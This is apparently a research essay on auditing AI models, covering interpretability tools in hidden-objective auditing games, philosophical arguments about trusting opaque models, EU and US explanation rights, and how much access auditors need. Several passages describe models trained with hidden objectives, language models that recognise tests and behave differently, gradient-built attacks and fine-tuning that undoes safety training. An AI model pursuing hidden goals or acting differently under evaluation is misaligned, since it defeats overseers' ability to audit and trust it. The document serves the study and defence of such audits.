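The best recent result for internals comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which used the auditing game again. Auditors with such an autoencoder found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. In a typical successful run, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed unnecessary chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder showed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

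Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented Oxford study. But it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already encoded some information about the study. This is legitimate, because a company auditing its own model could do the same. However, an auditor needs the model's weights and enough computing power to train two more models of a similar size.

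The choice of layer probably helped too. The activations came from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the rules for judging success. The earlier grader had given too little credit to auditors who found the motive through internals instead of training data, so the researchers added a rule to credit such evidence. This was reasonable, since the aim was to find the motive by any route. But the new rates are hard to compare with the 13% from 2025, because the grading rules, the auditor and its software had all changed.

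When auditors could search the training data, whether the autoencoder helped depended on which data they had. Auditors with only the first stage of the data, which contained the invented study, did well by searching it, and the autoencoder didn't help. Auditors with all the data did worse because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there, and the autoencoder raised their success rate. An auditor who searches the right documents may therefore gain nothing from the internals.

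Where the autoencoder helped auditors find the motive, it helped them explain odd behaviours they had already discovered by talking to the model, but it didn't significantly increase the number they found. Knowing the motive could help someone predict what else the model will do, but this experiment doesn't show that auditors made better predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues question whether such tools are even needed to suggest explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published four cases in which their descriptions pointed to a cause. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

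Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without revealing its cause, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour and both models, the right cause was among the first three explanations in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator could therefore have thought of these causes without reading activations, but would still have to determine which explanation was right. For the Russian answers, the faulty training examples confirmed the cause.

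### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the answer is sometimes visible in the prompt and sometimes only in the activations. In the auditing game, the prompt asks for a recipe but the activations refer to reward models, so the idea stands out. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that when a model is trained to keep a word secret, an auditor can find the word by looking for active concepts that don't appear in the conversation. In their own study, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the name "max", so reporting it gives the auditor no new information.

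This may explain Pando's results better than the difference between planted and natural behaviour does. Pando's rules are planted, but all ten fields appear in every prompt. A tool that reports which concepts are present can't identify the few that matter, so it fails much as it does on Gemma's natural mistakes.

In AuditBench's models, the training method affects how well tools work, even though all the behaviours were planted. Results from models trained on documents could overstate how well tools work if real faults develop in other ways, or understate it for tools designed for different kinds of fault. Nobody knows which method of planting behaviour produces the most realistic test, so an average over AuditBench's models can't predict how often a tool will work on a new model.

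The number of queries affects how much a tool helps, because each answer may reveal something the tool would otherwise have added. With three examples in Pando, relevance patching beat queries alone by about ten percentage points for models with no explanation or a misleading one. With ten examples the lead was four or five points, and it narrowed further with more. But internals don't always help when queries are scarce. The predictors in the CHIVE study couldn't query the model at all, and still gained nothing from its activations.

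That study also prohibited interventions, because changing the prompt would have revealed the answer and changing the activations would nearly have done so. This kept the test fair but excluded activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that describe activations. Relevance patching, which only estimates the effects of patching, was the most successful tool in Pando, but nobody has reported how well it predicts the effects of CHIVE's edits.

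## Does justified trust require looking inside?

If readings of a network's internals often fail to improve predictions, people who rely on a model may not need an explanation. Patients take drugs without knowing how they work, and sometimes nobody knows. The bioethicist Alex John London noted in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, though they had good evidence that it worked. He thinks a medical model that performs well in careful trials deserves trust on the same grounds.

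### Trusting a record

The general view, which philosophers call reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Oh describes the philosopher Juan Durán's version for software, which counts three kinds of evidence for reliability. The first is technical, such as how well developers designed and maintain the program. The second comes from scientific practice, including experts' assessments of the results, and the third is acceptance by scientific communities.

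So Durán asks for more than a good test score, but the argument still depends on the process continuing to work as it has so far. For a neural network, that mostly means that future inputs must resemble the tested ones.

Suppose a hospital tests networks A and B on 10,000 scans. The disease sign and the marker agree (both present or both absent) on 9,900 scans and disagree on 100. A uses the sign and makes no mistakes, while B uses the marker and is wrong on those 100, so its accuracy is 99%. At a second hospital, technicians add the marker to half of all scans at random, so the sign and the marker disagree half the time and B is wrong on half the scans.

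error at the new hospital = Σ (share of each kind of scan there × error rate on that kind)

B's error rates are the same at both hospitals: 0 when the sign and marker agree and 1 when they disagree. Only the proportion of scans on which they disagree has changed. Someone could have predicted the failure from a record that listed errors separately for each kind of scan, but not from the overall accuracy of 99%.

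A reliabilist can therefore reply that the first hospital kept the wrong sort of record. This reply is good, and it also fits the pneumonia network, whose weakness researchers found by testing it on another hospital's X-rays. But keeping the right record requires knowing which kinds of scan to separate and testing each kind. If the sign and marker had agreed on all 10,000 scans, the error rate on scans where they disagree would be unknown, and another million scans from the same hospital wouldn't help. An explanation is useful here even to a reliabilist, because someone who learns that B uses the marker knows to ask how the next hospital uses markers.

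The comparison with drugs is weakest where the inputs or the model can change. Aspirin is the same compound every year, but a company may replace its model every few months. Attackers also search for inputs that make a model fail. Some language models recognise tests, so the test inputs differ from ordinary ones in a way that the testers didn't intend. A good record justifies trust in a fixed model on the kinds of input that have been sampled, but it is much weaker evidence about other inputs or a changed model.

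### Readable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read without a separate explanation. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that either is wrong somewhere or matches the original everywhere and could replace it. She also argued that readable models can often be about as accurate as unreadable ones, especially on tables of meaningful entries such as income or age.

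The first premise matters in practice. If a surrogate agrees with a bank's model on 95% of 10,000 applications, 500 applicants get reasons for a decision that the bank's model didn't make. The other 9,500 may not be much better off, because a surrogate can reach the same decision from different entries on the application.

Oh replies that a readable model simplifies the world, just as an explanation simplifies a model, so anyone who accepts an imperfect match in the first case should accept one in the second. But when a readable model fits the world badly and makes bad decisions, a rejected applicant can still see the rule behind them and object to it. An explanation that fits the model badly shows the applicant a rule that the bank never applied.

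A better reply is that some post-hoc explanations aren't approximations. "The model would have approved you if you had missed no payments" describes the model's own output on another input. The measured effect of changing a hidden unit also describes the model's own behavior. Rudin's first premise applies to surrogates, LIME, and attribution graphs drawn from a substitute network, but not to explanations like these.

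How far the second premise holds depends on the task. It is plausible for a credit decision based on 20 columns of data, so a bank that prefers a neural network should at least compare it with a readable model. But no readable model comes close to the abilities of current language models, so Rudin's position amounts to advice not to use them for high-stakes decisions. That is a coherent policy, but it doesn't help someone who has to investigate a model already in use.

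### Partial accounts that people can test

Defenders of post-hoc explanation accept that most explanations are partly wrong. A completely accurate explanation of a complex network would be as hard to follow as the network itself, while one simple enough to follow must leave out or distort something. Oh takes this problem from the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz and answers it with "bounded factivity", which allows an explanation to simplify as long as its users know where it departs from the truth and test its implications. Scientists already use idealised models this way.

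Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and then used attributions and attention weights to see what the networks responded to. The best network focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, although research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells. The explanations also led the researchers to measure how far fat cells were from the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and body mass index.

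The evidence for that finding is the measured distance, not the heatmap. If the heatmaps had misrepresented the network, the researchers might have wasted time measuring the wrong thing, but they would have had a good chance of finding out. Post-hoc explanations can therefore lead to knowledge about diabetes without being fully faithful. The measurements don't establish that the network used the distance, though, since tissue can differ between patients and healthy people in ways that a network ignores. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on, and defends post-hoc methods mainly as a way to understand the phenomenon. A hospital deciding whether to trust the network needs to understand the model.

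Ghassemi and colleagues raised another objection in 2021, warning that doctors may become overconfident when they see an explanation. Oh answers that human experts also give reasons that may not match how they reached a judgement, and that nobody proposes to do without them. This shows only that experts' reasons need checking too. Oh's stronger point is that researchers can examine and rerun a network in ways that are impossible with a human brain, so they can hold its explanations to a stricter standard.

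Oh acknowledges that the defence relies on one case study, leaves out generative models and doesn't specify how much simplification is acceptable. The defence therefore offers little direct support for using post-hoc explanations in a safety audit of a language model.

### How much access auditors need

Cen and Alur compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. An auditor needs the trained model to see how the system behaves, but can find questionable choices in the other three. Around 2017, for example, part of Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which promoted emotional posts. An early audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify that choice.

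For Cen and Alur, an auditor needs at least the ability to query the trained model. Queries expose few trade secrets and require less expertise than inspecting weights. They also work better on software than on people. Recruiters who know they are being audited can hide their prejudices when they rate invented applications, but Cen and Alur consider a model's answers guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That guarantee is too strong for a language model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

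Some laws don't require auditors even to query the tool they audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the city's rules tell auditors to use records of past applicants, and allow test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant result. Past applicants differ in many ways, so a gap in selection rates doesn't show whether the tool responds to sex or to something correlated with it. Running the tool on pairs of applications that differ only in the entry for sex would show whether it responds to that entry.

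Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. The results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without removing the flaws they were meant to detect. If the system refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

Much of the case for white-box access doesn't depend on explaining the model, so the disappointing results for interpretability tools don't weaken that part of it. With gradients, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models, then trying the same text on the closed ones. An auditor can also test a model by training it further. A small number of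 harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training, which reveals abilities that the model still had but didn't show.

Casper and colleagues' argument for reading activations is less convincing. They imagine an auditor who suspects that a model adapts its answers to flatter the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence against such flattery. But a capable language model will usually represent what the user has just written, so the auditor will rarely get this result. And a classifier that detects the user's politics wouldn't show that politics affects the answers.

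The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, and would base the level of access on the hypothesis being tested. Queries can test whether applicants' names affect a hiring score, but no practical number of them can rule out a behaviour with a rare trigger. The papers still disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur worry about trade secrets, and doubt that audits tailored to each system can work on a large scale.

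Casper and colleagues answer the first worry by noting that a developer can run an auditor's tests on its own servers without handing over the weights. The auditor might develop the tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Remote access still needs careful design, because some internal values, such as weights multiplied by activations, could let someone reconstruct the model.

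### The right to an explanation of a credit decision

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the case (C-203/22) reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court's February 2025 ruling, *Automated credit assessment*, held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires Dun & Bradstreet to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

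The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so an input-output explanation can probably satisfy the ruling. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the ruling, because it isn't concise and intelligible enough. A list of a network's weights or a diagram of its hidden units would presumably fail for the same reason.

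Some input-output explanations would be inadequate, though. Shapley values with conditional filling-in can give credit to an entry that the model ignores, and a customer might conclude that the company had used it. That would be a poor description of the procedure "actually applied". Counterfactuals, or Shapley values with independent filling-in, are safer here.

The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

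Legal duties to explain decisions elsewhere vary in how much they require about a model's internals. US lenders must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the decision, and can't simply report that the applicant's score was too low. Methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs can supply such reasons. French law requires more of public bodies, which must disclose on request how the algorithm's parameters applied to the person's case, with their weighting where appropriate, and what operations the algorithm performed. Attribution scores might count as weightings, but they don't describe the algorithm's operations.

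### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system covered by Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that assessing individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk.

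In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the exceptions. Article 86 isn't among them, so it already applies. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are an exception, and for Annex III systems they apply only from 2 December 2027. The recitals of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex attribute the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't yet in place.

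A bank might argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, but a rejected applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. It is unclear which argument would succeed.

For fully automated credit decisions, this may not matter much, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that the GDPR right comes first where it applies. Article 86 may matter more when an employee makes the final decision using a model's score, since the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement. BEUC also wants Article 86 to be interpreted using the court's reasoning, which is reasonable but not yet settled law.

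An input-output explanation could identify the main elements of a decision, such as the applicant's missed payments. Neither it nor a study of the network's internals could describe the system's role in the procedure. For that, the bank has to explain how its staff used the score, for example whether they ever overruled it. The duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system, which may have bought it from another company and have only query access. This is another reason to doubt that Article 86 requires an account of hidden layers.

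People also need an authority to complain to. BEUC argues that an explanation should give people enough information to complain to a national authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several EU countries had not yet appointed the authorities they need.

### Access to general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Their developers have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief UK, regulators can now request technical documentation, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts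 to evaluate it.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers over applications built on these models when the same company or group makes both. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists requests for information, on-site inspections and fines. These powers could give the AI Office much more than black-box access, but they don't determine which tests it will run.

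Other outside evaluators mostly depend on what access a developer agrees to give them. When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, voluntary external audits of leading models seemed to involve only queries and limited documentation. Black-box access was still the norm in 2026.

None of these powers depends on a particular type of explanation. A single output can show that a model will produce something forbidden, and the regulator doesn't need to know how the model produced it. But a developer can't prove with outputs alone that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour.

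### Four uses compared

The table gives the evidence to seek first in four situations, and the point at which queries stop being enough.

| Use | Evidence to seek first | When internals become necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting one loan decision | The same model's output with one entry changed | When nobody can change the disputed information separately |
| Using a scan classifier at a new hospital | Errors on local scans, counted separately for each kind | When the suspected feature can't be edited out of the image |
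| Checking a model for rare hidden behaviour | Training data and varied attempts to provoke the behaviour | As soon as someone wants to claim that the behaviour is absent |
| Finding the cause of a known fault | Edits to an input that triggers the fault | When edits leave several possible causes, or the repair has to target part of the model |

For the loan, suppose the bank approves applicants who score at least 30, and its model calculates

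score = 20 × monthly income − 30 × monthly loan payments − 10 × number of missed payments

with income and loan payments in thousands of euros. An applicant who earns €3,000, pays €800 on other loans and has one missed payment on record scores 60 − 24 − 10 = 26. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the bank should run the model again without it. The score is then 36, so the mistake cost the applicant the loan. The bank could also report that an income of €3,200 would have been enough, but that wouldn't help the applicant to challenge the decision.

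The applicant can't run the model and may not trust the bank to run it honestly. Comparing explanations with other applicants is a weak check, because too few of them may be in a similar position. A better check would be for a court or data protection authority to have the bank rerun the saved version of the model under supervision, which doesn't require reading its weights. Examining the model's internals could become necessary if it scored recorded interviews and the applicant suspected that their accent had counted against them. If nobody could change the accent in the recording without changing other things, an investigator might have to alter the activations that represent it.

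The new hospital should start by running the classifier on its own scans without letting the results affect treatment. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 4,000 scans to get 200 diseased ones. If the classifier detects 186 of those 200 (93%), the 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 96%, so a hospital that requires at least 90% still needs more data. The overall rate may also hide poor detection on scans from one type of machine. The classifier might detect 156 of 160 cases on scans from fixed machines (97.5%) but only 30 of 40 on scans from portable ones (75%).

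To find out why, the hospital can cover the markers on the portable scans or swap them with markers from the fixed machines. Heatmaps grouped across many scans may suggest other features to test, but a normal-looking heatmap isn't a reason to approve the classifier. If the suspected cause is a faint texture that the portable machine leaves across the whole image, it may be impossible to remove without damaging the signs of disease. The hospital might then have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the classifier relies on the texture. It can still decide not to use the classifier on portable scans before it knows the cause.

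Rare hidden behaviour is different because a clean record provides so little evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10 million. The auditor tests a million ordinary conversations and sees nothing wrong. If the behaviour exists, the probability of that result is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905

so the auditor's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 9.1%. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model each day, the behaviour would appear about ten times a day.

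The auditor should therefore search the training data and try unusual prompts before running more ordinary tests. In the AuditBench experiments, the best tool for exposing planted behaviours didn't need access to the model's internals. But failing to provoke a behaviour isn't strong evidence that it is absent, so the auditor also needs to attack the model using gradients, train it further and read its activations. Suppose these methods would detect half of all such behaviours and raise a false alarm on 5% of models without one. A clean result would then lower the estimated probability of a hidden behaviour from 9.1% to about 5%. That detection rate is invented, and real rates are known only for behaviours that researchers planted.

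A known fault is easier to study because the investigator has an input that triggers it. If one paragraph in a 64-paragraph prompt causes the fault, the investigator can remove half the paragraphs, see whether the fault remains, and continue with whichever half contains the cause. This takes six rounds, or 180 runs with 30 runs per round to allow for randomness. Halving can fail if two distant paragraphs cause the fault together, and the investigator then has to try removing different combinations of paragraphs.

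Editing the prompt can't always reveal what caused a failure. If a system refuses harmless requests, the investigator may need to run the model without its filter, which requires access to the separate parts but not to the weights. If the model answers in the wrong language, the cause may be in the training data. Investigators need the model's internals to find out what it represented while it acted, such as whether it represented an action as forbidden, and engineers need them to repair a particular component. Casper and colleagues warn that simply training a model on the examples it got wrong may not fix the underlying problem. Engineers should test any repair on new inputs that weren't used to find the fault.
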